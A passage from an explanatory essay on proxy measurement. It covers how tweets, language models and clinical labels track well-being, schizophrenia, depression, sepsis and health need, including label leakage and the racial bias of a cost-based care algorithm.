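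A second test, which the researchers had registered in advance, used tweets by Austrians and gave a correlation of 0.63. This rose to 0.90 when they compared each day's mood with the next day's tweets, but they chose that adjustment after seeing the data. One component, the list of negative words, had a correlation of only 0.03 with mood on the forum, perhaps because people complained using Austrian dialect words that weren't on the list.

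The twenty days were a short period during the second wave of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the news gave everyone reason to feel better or worse at the same time. Pellert and colleagues say the method works especially well when mood varies a lot, so it may do worse in a quiet month. *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large* (2021) provides some evidence over a longer period. It compared emotion in tweets with two years of a representative British survey and found that the tweets were also informative about people who don't use Twitter. Its measure took account of users' demographics, since one that ignores gender risks giving men's tweets too much weight.

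### Why "love" is commoner in less satisfied counties

The largest comparison of methods is *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020), which used 1.53 billion tweets to estimate well-being in 1,208 American counties and checked the estimates against 1.73 million telephone interviews by the polling company Gallup. One method, LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), counts words from fixed lists, including one for positive emotion. Another, LabMT, averages online workers' ratings, from "sad" to "happy", of about 10,000 common words. Others are trained on sentences rated for emotion, on people who reported their life satisfaction, or on the Gallup results for the counties themselves.

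| Method | Correlation with life satisfaction | Correlation with happiness |
|---|---|---|
| LIWC positive words | −0.21 | −0.13 |
| LIWC positive words, three words removed | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| LIWC negative words | −0.32 | −0.27 |
| LabMT | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| LabMT, 15 words removed | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Model trained on rated sentences (positive score) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Model trained on individuals' life satisfaction | 0.39 | 0.23 |
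| Model trained on the counties' survey results | 0.62 | 0.51 |

Counties that used more negative words were less satisfied, as expected, but counties that used more positive words were not more satisfied. Three words, "lol", "love" and "good", made up about a quarter of all the positive words that LIWC counted, and all were more common in counties with lower incomes and lower well-being. People write "lol" to flirt, to soften a remark or to be sarcastic, so it doesn't reliably indicate laughter. The misleading words were also more common in the South and Southeast, which suggests a regional style of writing.

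Income and education seem to explain nearly all of the reversal. Counties' life satisfaction correlated at 0.59 with an index of income and education, and LIWC's positive words correlated at −0.40 with such an index. If income and education were the only connection between positive words and satisfaction, the two would correlate at 0.59 × −0.40 = −0.24, close to the observed −0.21. The same calculation for LabMT gives −0.25, and the observed correlation was −0.27. Adjusting for age, gender and race, or comparing only counties in the same state, made little difference. Adjusting for income and education greatly reduced most of the correlations, including some that had appeared to support the word measures.

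Jaidka and colleagues also studied 2,321 individual Facebook users and found a correlation of 0.04 between LIWC's positive words and life satisfaction, so the reversal doesn't mean that people who write "love" are less satisfied. Liu, Tov and colleagues (2015) had likewise found no correlation between positive expressions on Facebook and life satisfaction in *Do Facebook Status Updates Reflect Subjective Well-Being?* Individuals differ in many ways that affect their vocabulary. Averaging over everyone in a county removes most of those differences and leaves what the residents have in common, such as income and dialect. A word's frequency can therefore correlate clearly with life satisfaction across places, positively or negatively, even when it barely correlates with satisfaction across individuals.

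### Learning from the survey

The predictions of models trained on the counties' survey results had correlations between 0.51 and 0.64 with Gallup's measures of life satisfaction, happiness, worry and sadness. Most of the other methods did badly on worry. For example, counties where people used more of LIWC's positive words reported more worry rather than less, with a correlation of 0.11.

The methods in the table do better when their training labels are closer to the survey used to judge them. Methods trained on ratings of isolated words did worst, and those trained on ratings of sentences did better. Training on individuals' reported life satisfaction worked better still for predicting life satisfaction, and training on the county results themselves worked best. Even the repair of the word lists depended on the survey, because the researchers identified the misleading words partly by their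 correlations with Gallup's results.

A model trained this way can predict life satisfaction without detecting expressions of happiness. People in prosperous counties mention "taxes" and "mortgages" more, so the model can use these unpleasant-sounding words as signs of high satisfaction. That is appropriate given its target, but it means the model's success isn't independent evidence that tweets reveal feelings. The index of income and education had a correlation of 0.59 with life satisfaction, so a model that only inferred a county's wealth and schooling from its tweets could come close to 0.62. However, Jaidka and colleagues report that their model explained some variation beyond socioeconomic indicators.

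Kjell and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, report a larger advantage for tweets. Measured against a different survey, by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Twitter models reached 0.54, compared with 0.35 for income alone, though income alone is a weaker baseline than income and education together.

They also argue from such results that self-presentation on social media is a manageable problem. Even if people post only their best moments, a model trained on survey answers learns to use whatever words predict those answers. This is a good reply to the worry that curated posts contain no information, but it doesn't address distortions in the survey, such as regional differences in how people use the scale, which the model also learns.

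These models are still useful because telephone interviews are expensive, and a model fitted where interviews are plentiful can estimate satisfaction in counties with too few of them. Models that Jaidka and colleagues trained on tweets from 2012 and 2013 predicted the differences between counties in 2015 and 2016 nearly as well. But since rich counties mostly stay rich, that result doesn't establish that the models would detect a sudden drop in one county's happiness.

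### Newer classifiers, same gap

The Human Flourishing Geographic Index is a recent attempt to improve on word lists without training on a survey. It uses language models to classify about 10 billion tweets for expressions of happiness, life satisfaction, inner peace, depression, anxiety and other states. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (Iacus, Porro and Qi, 2026) compares the index with the World Values Survey in 30 countries. The paper combines the text measures of the five states named above into one underlying score for each country, and three survey questions, on happiness, life satisfaction and control over one's life, into another.

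Each of the five text measures correlated with their common score at 0.92 or higher, ignoring sign, but that score correlated with the survey score at only 0.25. Because there were so few countries, the 95% confidence interval for the second correlation ran from −0.08 to 0.58, so the true relationship could be absent or fairly strong. The agreement among the text measures doesn't show that they are accurate, because they come from the same posts and the same kind of classifier and could share errors.

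The result was clearer for religion. Religious expression in tweets correlated with religious belief in the survey at 0.58, with an interval from 0.39 to 0.77. For pain and poor health, which Iacus and colleagues checked against the European Social Survey, the correlation was 0.50 when they averaged each country's years and 0.23 when they kept the years separate. They suggest that the match is better where the two sources measure more similar things. For well-being, the text measures included depression and anxiety, but the survey score did not. Another possible reason is that believers have less reason to hide their faith in public than unhappy people have to hide their unhappiness.

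### Asking a language model to guess

Language models learn from a great deal of writing about what makes people happy, so researchers have also tried using them to estimate happiness directly. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) used data from 1,000 World Values Survey respondents in each of 64 countries. They turned each person's answers about age, income, health, work and attitudes into a short description, and had four models predict the person's life satisfaction from it. For comparison, they fitted ordinary regressions to part of the same data and tested them on the rest.

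The regressions were off by an average of 1.37 points, and the language models by between 1.57 points (GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B) and 1.80 points (Gemma 3 27B), with Claude 3.5 Haiku in between. All four language models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are far behind current ones. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* also asked the models for a number from 0 to 10, although the survey's scale starts at 1. The mismatch may have added slightly to the errors.

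The models' errors were largest for the least satisfied people, and in countries with lower incomes and less internet access, which contribute less to the text that models learn from. After adjustment for people's circumstances, countries' average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below that of the United States to 1.0 above it, but the models' predictions were mostly within half a point of the United States. The models gave too little weight to income and people's sense of freedom, and three of the four gave too much to education.

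Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute part of this to reliance on similar wording. They gave the models invented research findings that linked one imaginary experience, such as hearing unicorn voices, to high life satisfaction and another, such as having a dinosaur companion, to low life satisfaction. Three of the four models then gave intermediate predictions for phrases whose wording fell between the two. This shows sensitivity to wording, but the experiment can't establish that reliance on wording caused the errors about Ethiopia or Iraq, because wording is the only information anyone has about imaginary experiences.

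*Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025), the published version of the study, points out that the regressions learned from the survey's life satisfaction answers and the language models did not. This gave the regressions an advantage, as access to the survey's answers did with the county models. The paper concludes that language models should not replace people's own reports.

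In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) repeated the exercise in September 2026 with six newer models and 93,901 people in 66 countries. People's reported satisfaction rose by 0.22 points for each step up a ten-step income ladder, and all six models' predictions rose by 0.24 to 0.28. The models also reproduced the pattern that satisfaction varies more among poorer people than among richer people. But within income groups, their predictions varied much less than people's answers, with standard deviations between 24% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 60% (GPT-5.6 Luna) lower.

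Even good guesses would show some of that shortfall. The best guess under squared error is the average for people with the same description, and averages vary less than individuals. If the descriptions accounted for 30% of the variance in satisfaction, the best possible guesses would understate its standard deviation by 45% (1 − √0.3). The regressions that Powdthavee fitted to the survey's own answers also understated the spread. So the model with the widest spread isn't necessarily the most accurate. But the narrow spread matters when the guesses are treated as a population of real people, for instance to count how many are very dissatisfied, and the models often got such counts wrong.

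### Choosing between two lives

Language models did better at predicting choices. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, showed Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories described work, family, friendships and death, and the researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death. Their main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same pairs before publishing the human results, so it could not have learned the answers from the published study.

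Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4 agreed with a random person about 66% of the time when it answered without reasoning first and 68% when it reasoned first, with correlations of 0.33 and 0.36. The model's choice therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

This doesn't require the model to understand anyone especially well. Suppose 71% of people choose the first story. Someone who always names the majority's favourite will agree with a random person 71% of the time. Two random people will agree only 59% of the time (0.71² + 0.29²), since both must choose the first story or both the second. Respondents who saw the same pair again about four weeks later also made the same choice only 74% of the time. After allowing for this inconsistency, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 identifies the majority's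 true preference in 86% of pairs, or 92% with reasoning, though both estimates have standard errors of about 12 percentage points.

The researchers also worked out how much income people and GPT-5.4 would trade for other things. The model's immediate answers implied a value for a longer life about 45% higher than people's, and a value for avoiding hardship at work about 30% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. With reasoning, both values were too high, and the value for a longer life was more than double people's. But the order of the stories affected the immediate answers about five times as strongly as it affected people's answers, and in the opposite direction.

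The study is good evidence that a model trained on text can estimate what most Americans would choose. Predicting what a particular American would choose is harder, and giving GPT-5.4 details about a respondent's age, family and attitudes didn't meaningfully help. The life someone prefers is also not necessarily a happier one, since they might choose a longer life with more money and be no more content in it.

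### Answers in people's own words

Text matches questionnaires best when the writer is answering the question the questionnaire asks. In *Language-based assessments can predict psychological and subjective well-being*, people described in speech or writing how satisfied they were with their lives and how much autonomy they had, then completed standard questionnaires. Predictions from models based on BERT, an older language system, had correlations of 0.16 to 0.63 with the questionnaire scores. GPT-4, released in 2023, reached 0.75 for life satisfaction but only 0.49 for autonomy.

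The figure of 0.75 is far above the 0.17 that Kramer found for ordinary posts, and better software is probably only part of the reason. Someone who answers a question about their life with "I'm mostly content, but I wish I saw my children more" has already given a self-report, and the model only has to convert it into a number. Someone posting about a football match hasn't been asked how they feel about their life.

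Even when people write for a psychological programme, the tone of their text can differ from how they say they feel. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot trial of a chatbot that teaches mindfulness, found that the tone of participants' writing improved more with that chatbot than with a general one. Participants also rated their mood by choosing an emoji, and those ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. The emoji scale was coarse and may have missed a real improvement, or the chatbot may have changed how people wrote more than how they felt.

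## How can a model score well on its proxy and fail on the real target?

A model trained on a proxy can score well on held-out data by learning patterns that correlate with the proxy but not with the target. It can also score well if its inputs include the measurements used to calculate the labels, because it then only has to learn that calculation. Both problems are easiest to study in medicine, where researchers can compare a proxy label with a clinician's diagnosis.

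Researchers who build such models say that a model has internal validity if it predicts the labels of new cases from the same source as its training data. It has external validity if it also works on the people it is meant for. (Experimenters use "internal validity" differently, for whether a study supports its own conclusion about cause and effect.)

### Three stand-ins for a diagnosis

Psychiatrists diagnose schizophrenia by examining patients. Few researchers can obtain diagnosed patients' posts, so many have labelled social media users by what they do online. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (Chancellor and De Choudhury, 2020) reviewed 75 studies. In 25, researchers inferred a condition from the communities people joined or the accounts they followed, and in 17 from people's own statements. In 33 of the 75, researchers accepted their initial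 labels without checking them.

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested three of these labels for schizophrenia:

- **Following:** 861 Twitter users who followed the account of a support organisation for people with schizophrenia and their carers.
- **Stating:** 412 Twitter users who had posted that they had a diagnosis.
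- **Vetted statements:** 153 Twitter users whose statements two psychiatrists judged genuine after reading the surrounding posts.

The researchers trained one classifier on each group, comparing it with random Twitter users who were similarly active. They trained a fourth on 68 clinically diagnosed patients and 46 healthy volunteers, all of whom had donated their Facebook or Twitter archives. Every classifier used the frequencies of common words and phrases, and word categories from LIWC.

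To measure internal validity, they used cross-validation, which means holding out one part of the training data at a time and testing on it. They then ran all four classifiers on another 20 patients and 9 healthy volunteers:

| Trained on | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on patients and volunteers | Patients identified | Volunteers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 of 20 | 5 of 9 |
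| Stating | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 of 20 | 7 of 9 |
| Vetted statements | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 of 20 | 8 of 9 |
| Patients | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 of 20 | 1 of 9 |

The classifier with the best internal score did worst on patients. Its AUC of 0.20, much worse than guessing, means that it scored a healthy volunteer above a patient four times out of five. Reversing its scores would produce an AUC of 0.80, nearly as good as the patient-trained classifier's. It had therefore detected a real difference between the groups but associated it with the wrong group, an error nobody could have discovered from the Twitter data alone.

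### What the first classifier had learned

The words that counted most towards a prediction of schizophrenia in the first classifier included "mental health", "help", "illness", "suicide" and "stigma", while swear words counted against it. People who campaign about mental health or work in it write roughly this way, and the followers of a support organisation probably include clinicians, charities and relatives as well as patients.

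The patients mostly didn't write that way. The classifier labelled one patient healthy because that person swore a great deal, and it flagged a healthy volunteer whose posts included the phrase "mental screenshot of notes". The classifier trained on vetted statements missed a patient who posted mainly about travel and hobbies.

Suppose 30% of the account's followers use the word "stigma", compared with 3% of random Twitter users. A classifier trained to separate these groups will learn to treat the word as strong evidence of schizophrenia. If 2% of patients and 4% of healthy people use it, the word is actually weak evidence against schizophrenia. The classifier has correctly estimated how followers differ from random users, but that difference doesn't match the one between patients and healthy people. A proxy based on the difference between two groups fails like this whenever the groups differ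 in something besides the construct.

The researchers' sampling made the task even easier. They excluded from the Twitter comparison group anyone who had mentioned schizophrenia, so any user who mentioned the illness had to be in the other group.

This also explains how the classifier with the best internal score could have the worst external one. People who publicly follow a support account are interested in its subject and write about it, so they are easy to tell from random users. Schizophrenia itself affects posts less conspicuously, which is probably why the classifier trained on patients reached only 0.76 in cross-validation. A high internal score partly reflects how much the proxy group stands out. But a lower internal score isn't necessarily a good sign, since training on vetted statements gave better results than training on unvetted ones on both tests.

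### Twenty patients and nine volunteers

With only 29 people in the final test, the AUCs are imprecise. By a standard formula, the 0.51 has a standard error of about 0.12, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.28 to 0.74. The test is therefore too small to show whether vetting the statements helped. But each proxy classifier's cross-validation score lies above the 95% interval for its score on patients, so the drop is too large to attribute to chance.

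A more serious problem is that all the proxy data came from Twitter, while 99% of the patients' and volunteers' posts came from Facebook, so some of the fall may come from the change of platform. Ernala and colleagues checked for this by comparing word vectors from the two platforms, using a similarity score on which 1 means the vectors point the same way. They got 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for volunteers, and concluded that the language was equivalent. Yet they treated a similarity of 0.91 between the support account's followers and the patients as a sign that those two groups differ. The calculations aren't identical, but it is hard to see how 0.84 can establish equivalence if 0.91 indicates a difference.

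The mix of platforms also differed between patients and volunteers in the clinical data. Facebook supplied the archives of 83% of the patients but only 58% of the volunteers, so a classifier that only recognised Facebook posts would have an AUC of about 0.62. The fourth classifier's 0.82 is another internal score, because the 20 test patients came from the same study as the 68 training patients. It might fall too at a different hospital or on a different platform.

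The study is strong evidence that good scores on the proxies did not predict performance on these patients. It shows less clearly how much of the failure came from the labels rather than from the platform, the privacy of the accounts or the fact that the patients were in treatment.

### Later studies of the same problem

Better labels don't guarantee good predictions. For *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* (2022), Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues avoided the change of platform by recruiting 1,006 Twitter users who completed questionnaires on depression and eight other aspects of mental health. They trained a model to predict depression severity on 70% of the participants and tested it on the other 30%. Its predictions were weak and not specific to depression. Some earlier models may therefore have scored well only because their labels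 were easier to predict than the illness.

*Contextual Gaps in Machine Learning for Mental Illness Prediction* (2023) examined a classifier trained on people's statements about their own diagnoses. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.91. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the classifier finds, and 1 is perfect. The researchers also examined the data and the model qualitatively, and found major conceptual errors that were not apparent from the score. The training data represented a narrow range of experiences of diagnosis, and the model had the same limitation. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible*, describe the finding as showing that disclosure posts capture only a small part of what people with eating disorders go through.

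A test set can also omit the kind of material a model will be used on. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) examined a system that used a filter to select relevant tweets and a classifier to identify symptoms of depression in them. The classifier was trained only on sentences that contained symptoms. The system's average F1 was about 0.9 on similar sentences, but on real tweets the filter let almost everything through, and the classifier labeled banter about sport as symptoms with high confidence. The validation on real tweets was itself weak, since it used only 150 tweets and one human annotator.

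Shani and Stade (2025), in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, list unvalidated labels first among the field's measurement problems. They run no new test and take their evidence about social media from Ernala and colleagues. They add that people's reports of a past depression diagnosis agree only modestly with structured interviews. They accept that interviewing everyone in a large dataset is often impossible, and recommend checking the proxy against a clinical measure in at least some participants.

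Some researchers have responded by narrowing their claims. Ma and colleagues studied 739 Reddit users who had disclosed a diagnosis, and removed the disclosure before analysing the other posts. They measure "language-visible burden", which they define as a property of the text rather than of anyone's clinical condition. This target is defensible, but a clinician would still need to know how it relates to illness.

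### The same AUC, different patients

A model can have a good AUC and still make large errors, even when tested against a respectable measure, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding five points to everyone's predicted depression score leaves the AUC unchanged but puts many more people over the threshold for treatment.

Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, measured how much this matters. The study used 11 open language models with varying instructions and scoring rules, 880 combinations in all, to rate 189 interviews. It then compared the ratings with the participants' answers to a standard depression questionnaire, on which about 30% were above the screening threshold. In their typical configurations, two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had almost the same AUC:

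| For every 100 people, 30 of them above the threshold | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| People above the threshold whom the model misses | 14 | 1 |

Both models are far behind current ones, and Lin found that larger models ranked people better. But the larger models weren't better calibrated, and even for the largest, the share of people flagged varied by tens of percentage points depending on the instructions and scoring. Reversing the letters of the answer options, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share flagged by a median of 21 points.

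### When the model rebuilds the definition

The classifiers trained on Twitter data failed because their labels were too loosely connected to the illness. A model can also fail because its labels are too closely connected to its inputs.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital defines a disease by a blood test, labelling patients "ill" if their reading is above 10 and "well" otherwise. It trains a model to predict these labels from the blood reading, temperature, age and pain. The model learns the rule "above 10 means ill" and correctly labels all 100 patients in the held-out test set, 20 of whom have readings above 10. Once the model has learned this rule, the loss is zero, so learning how temperature or pain relates to the disease can't reduce it further.

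Now a clinic without a laboratory uses the model on 100 similar patients. The software fills in the missing blood reading with the average, 7, and the model labels every patient healthy. This is correct for the 80 who are healthy, but it misses all 20 who are ill. A model trained without the blood reading might flag 25 people, 14 of them correctly. Its accuracy would be only 83% (14 ill and 69 healthy), but it would be far more useful to the clinic.

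The perfect score also does not show whether 10 is the right threshold. If five people with high readings are healthy and five with low readings are ill, the model is wrong about all ten, but the held-out test counts all ten as correct.

Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, demonstrated this with records from 620 intensive care patients in Mannheim, Germany. Doctors there score liver function from 0 to 4 by the blood level of bilirubin, a pigment that the liver removes. Levels up to 1.2 milligrams per decilitre score 0, and levels above 11.9 score 4. A neural network with 43 inputs, including bilirubin, predicted the score with 97% accuracy on held-out data. When the researchers replaced every bilirubin reading with the average, the network predicted 0 in 99.7% of cases. Its accuracy fell to 76.3%, about the share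 of cases whose true score was 0.

They conclude that the network failed to learn alternative patterns from the other inputs. That is probably right, but there may not have been much to learn. A second network, trained without bilirubin from the start, was also only 76% accurate. A simpler model using four other blood measurements accounted for 26% of the variation in the scores, so the alternatives had some value but could not replace bilirubin.

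Hagmann and colleagues find such inputs by fitting a model that adds up a separate curve for each input. They look for the smallest set of inputs that reproduces the labels almost perfectly, then check whether the curves for all the other inputs go flat when that set is included. If an input merely predicts the label well, the other inputs still help predict it, so their curves don't all go flat. With bilirubin in the model, the fit was 100%, the other curves were flat, and the bilirubin curve had steps at the exact thresholds in the scoring rule.

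The method gave a more worrying result for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the usual definition, a patient has sepsis if they have a suspected or confirmed infection and an organ-failure score of at least 2. Researchers usually infer suspicion of infection from records of antibiotics and blood cultures. In the Mannheim data, 98% of the observations with a suspected infection also met the organ-failure condition, so the label recorded little more than whether a doctor had already suspected an infection. Suspected infection alone reproduced the labels with a fit of 98%. Without it, the fit from five other measurements was 6%. An early-warning system built this way would score very well in testing but would mostly warn doctors about patients they were already treating.

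The problem seems to be common. Hagmann and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies on predicting sepsis, 21 of which used labels calculated from rules of this kind. *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of models that screen for autism, describes the same fault in two public datasets, where questionnaire answers both determine the label and serve as inputs.

Bilirubin is a legitimate measure for assessing a liver, but it shouldn't both define the label and serve as an input to the model, because a hospital that has the reading can look up the score without a neural network. Hagmann and colleagues suggest taking the labels from a separate source, or training the model to forecast the measurements and then applying the definition to the forecasts. They expect that predicting tomorrow's label from today's measurements would not be enough, because today's bilirubin is usually close to tomorrow's,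 but they didn't test this.

### Inputs that arrive too late, or ask the question themselves

A related fault, called leakage, occurs when the training data contain information that won't be available when people use the model. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the example of a dataset in which one source supplies mostly ill patients, another supplies mostly healthy ones, and the patients are numbered in order. A model can then predict illness from the patient number.

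A model that predicts outcomes during a hospital stay can also score well in testing but fail in use if it relies on billing codes, which staff finalise only after the patient has left. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* that 40.2% of published models of this kind used codes from the same stay. In records of 180,640 patients, such codes predicted deaths in hospital with high accuracy. The most important codes included those for brain death and palliative care, which aren't available in time to be useful for prediction.

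Text can carry the label more subtly when it consists of answers to the questions that determine the label. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (Li, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this inflates results for depression. The 110 participants, recruited at a university, each had two interviews. One covered each official symptom of depression, and the interviewers' records of the answers supplied the label. The other covered life history, including work, relationships, sleep and health. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, estimated the number of symptoms from each transcript. Its estimates correlated with the label at 0.90 for the symptom interview and 0.57 for the life history interview.

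The participants had also filled in a separate depression questionnaire. When the researchers used that as the target, the advantage disappeared: predictions from the symptom interview correlated with it at 0.53, and predictions from the life history at 0.55. The interviewers' symptom counts correlated with the questionnaire at only 0.58, so a model that copied those counts perfectly could not have done much better.

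Li and colleagues therefore regard the 0.90 as a measure of reliability, meaning how closely the model agrees with a human rater who has the same answers, and the 0.57 as a measure of validity. A clinic that has already held the symptom interview can count the symptoms itself, so the model is more useful where nobody has asked about them. The 0.57 is the better guide to how it would perform there.

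## What happens when decisions about people rest on a proxy?

An organisation that uses a proxy to decide who gets help will overlook people who need it but whose circumstances keep the proxy low. Predicting the proxy more accurately doesn't prevent this, and can make it worse. In the best-documented case, an American algorithm selected patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs, and it passed over Black patients who were sicker than White patients it selected. Decisions also affect the data that later models learn from, because they change some outcomes and leave others unrecorded.

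### Cost in place of illness

Many American health systems run care management programmes for patients with complex needs, offering dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients likely to benefit most, and assume these are the ones with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

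For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually good access to the inputs, predictions and training target of one widely used tool. They could compare these with patients' health records at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Their main sample contained 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

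At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The disparity came from the algorithm's label, which was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Race was not an input. The score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, spending the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, spending was $1,801 a year lower for Black patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system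 and the way doctors treat Black patients. Black patients also had less spending on surgery and specialists and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

### Two equally ill patients

A model can predict the cost of people's care accurately and still be wrong about how much care they need. Suppose Anna and Beth are equally ill. Anna gets all the care she needs, which will cost $5,000 next year. Beth lives far from a clinic and can't easily take time off work, so she gets 80% as much, which will cost $4,000. The programme enrols anyone with a predicted cost above $4,500, so accurate predictions would enrol Anna but not Beth.

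| | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the care she needs | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Access to care | 100% | 80% |
| Actual cost | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Predicted cost | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Enrolled | Yes | No |

If there are thousands of patients like each of them, the model predicts cost perfectly in both groups, so a held-out test would show no errors. Yet the model underestimates the needs of everyone in Beth's position. To reach the cut-off, a patient with Beth's access must be ill enough to need $5,625 of care, since 80% of $5,625 is $4,500.

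The model doesn't need data on which group a patient belongs to, because last year's bills already reflect the patient's access to care. A cruder model that couldn't distinguish the two groups would predict $4,500 for everybody if the groups were the same size. Each prediction would be off by $500, but Anna and Beth would get the same one. Better data would correct the cost predictions, but the model would then rate Anna and Beth differently despite their equal need.

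The measurement error here is differential, since it depends on the patient's group. If everyone had 80% access, costs would be lower but patients would rank in the same order, and the programme could lower its cut-off.

### Changing the label

Cost was a conventional choice of label. The programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten of the most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But evidence suggests that the programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce overall spending, so other labels would suit them at least as well.

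Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They then looked at the 3% of held-out patients whom each model scored highest:

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
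|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own label, but none does very badly on the others. A developer who compared only the first three columns of figures might think the choice of label is a minor technical matter, although it nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the top group.

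The study's most quoted figure comes from a separate simulation of a score with no racial gap in health. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase is better read as a measure of the disparity than as a forecast of what a new label would achieve. The simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which would not be available to any model in advance, and it never replaced a White patient with a sicker White patient.

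After finishing the analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's maker. The company repeated the work on its own data from 3,695,943 patients and also found that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, an excess of 48,772. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. These figures don't show whether any patient received better care, and when the paper appeared the researchers and the company were still working towards a version for general use.

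### Fairness checks that use the same proxy

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) uses "label bias" for cases in which the relationship between a proxy and its construct differs systematically between groups. When the proxy is a consequence of the construct, as spending is of illness, the label is unbiased only if group membership doesn't help to predict spending among equally ill people.

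Label bias can also mislead an auditor. A common fairness test checks whether people with the same score have the same average outcome in each group. In the invented example, everyone with a score of $4,500 goes on to cost $4,500, so the model passes. But those with full access need $4,500 of care and those with 80% access need $5,625. An auditor who has only the costs can't see the difference. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) makes the general point that an algorithm can satisfy fairness criteria for groups while predicting the wrong quantity.

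Mhasawade and colleagues demonstrated this with synthetic records that Obermeyer's team had released to imitate the originals. They trained a model to predict cost without using race. At the referral threshold, White patients cost more than Black patients with the same score, which an auditor might see as a fault to correct. Adding race as an input made the costs equal but widened the gap in chronic conditions. This change corresponds to moving from the crude model to the accurate one in the example of Anna and Beth.

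The analysis needs at least one unbiased proxy for comparison and uses the number of chronic conditions. That number may be biased too, since a condition enters the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

An average over all patients can also hide the problem. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same synthetic data and converted the cost-based score into a prediction of illness. They found no detectable error overall, but when they grouped similar patients, the score predicted too little illness for the sickest third of the records and too much for the rest. Black patients were over-represented in that third, and a gap between Black and White patients remained within it. Correcting the score for very ill patients would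 therefore help Black patients disproportionately but wouldn't remove the disparity.

### How earlier decisions distort the record

Cost misrepresents need because people differ in the care they get. Other labels go wrong because somebody has already made a decision about the person. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, draw a causal diagram of how such labels arise. It links the facts available to a model, the facts that only a human decision-maker knows, the decision, the construct and the recorded proxy. From it they identify five sources of what they call target variable bias:

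| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | The record differs systematically from the construct | Courts use re-arrest to stand for reoffending, but police miss many offences and may arrest one group more readily |
| Intervention effects | The decision changes the outcome | Tutoring gets a struggling student through a course, and the records make the student look safe |
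| Selective labels | The outcome is visible only after one of the possible decisions | Nobody learns whether a defendant held in jail would have come to court if released |
| Selection bias | Past decisions leave some groups under-represented in the data | A model predicts re-arrest less well for groups to whom judges have usually denied bail |
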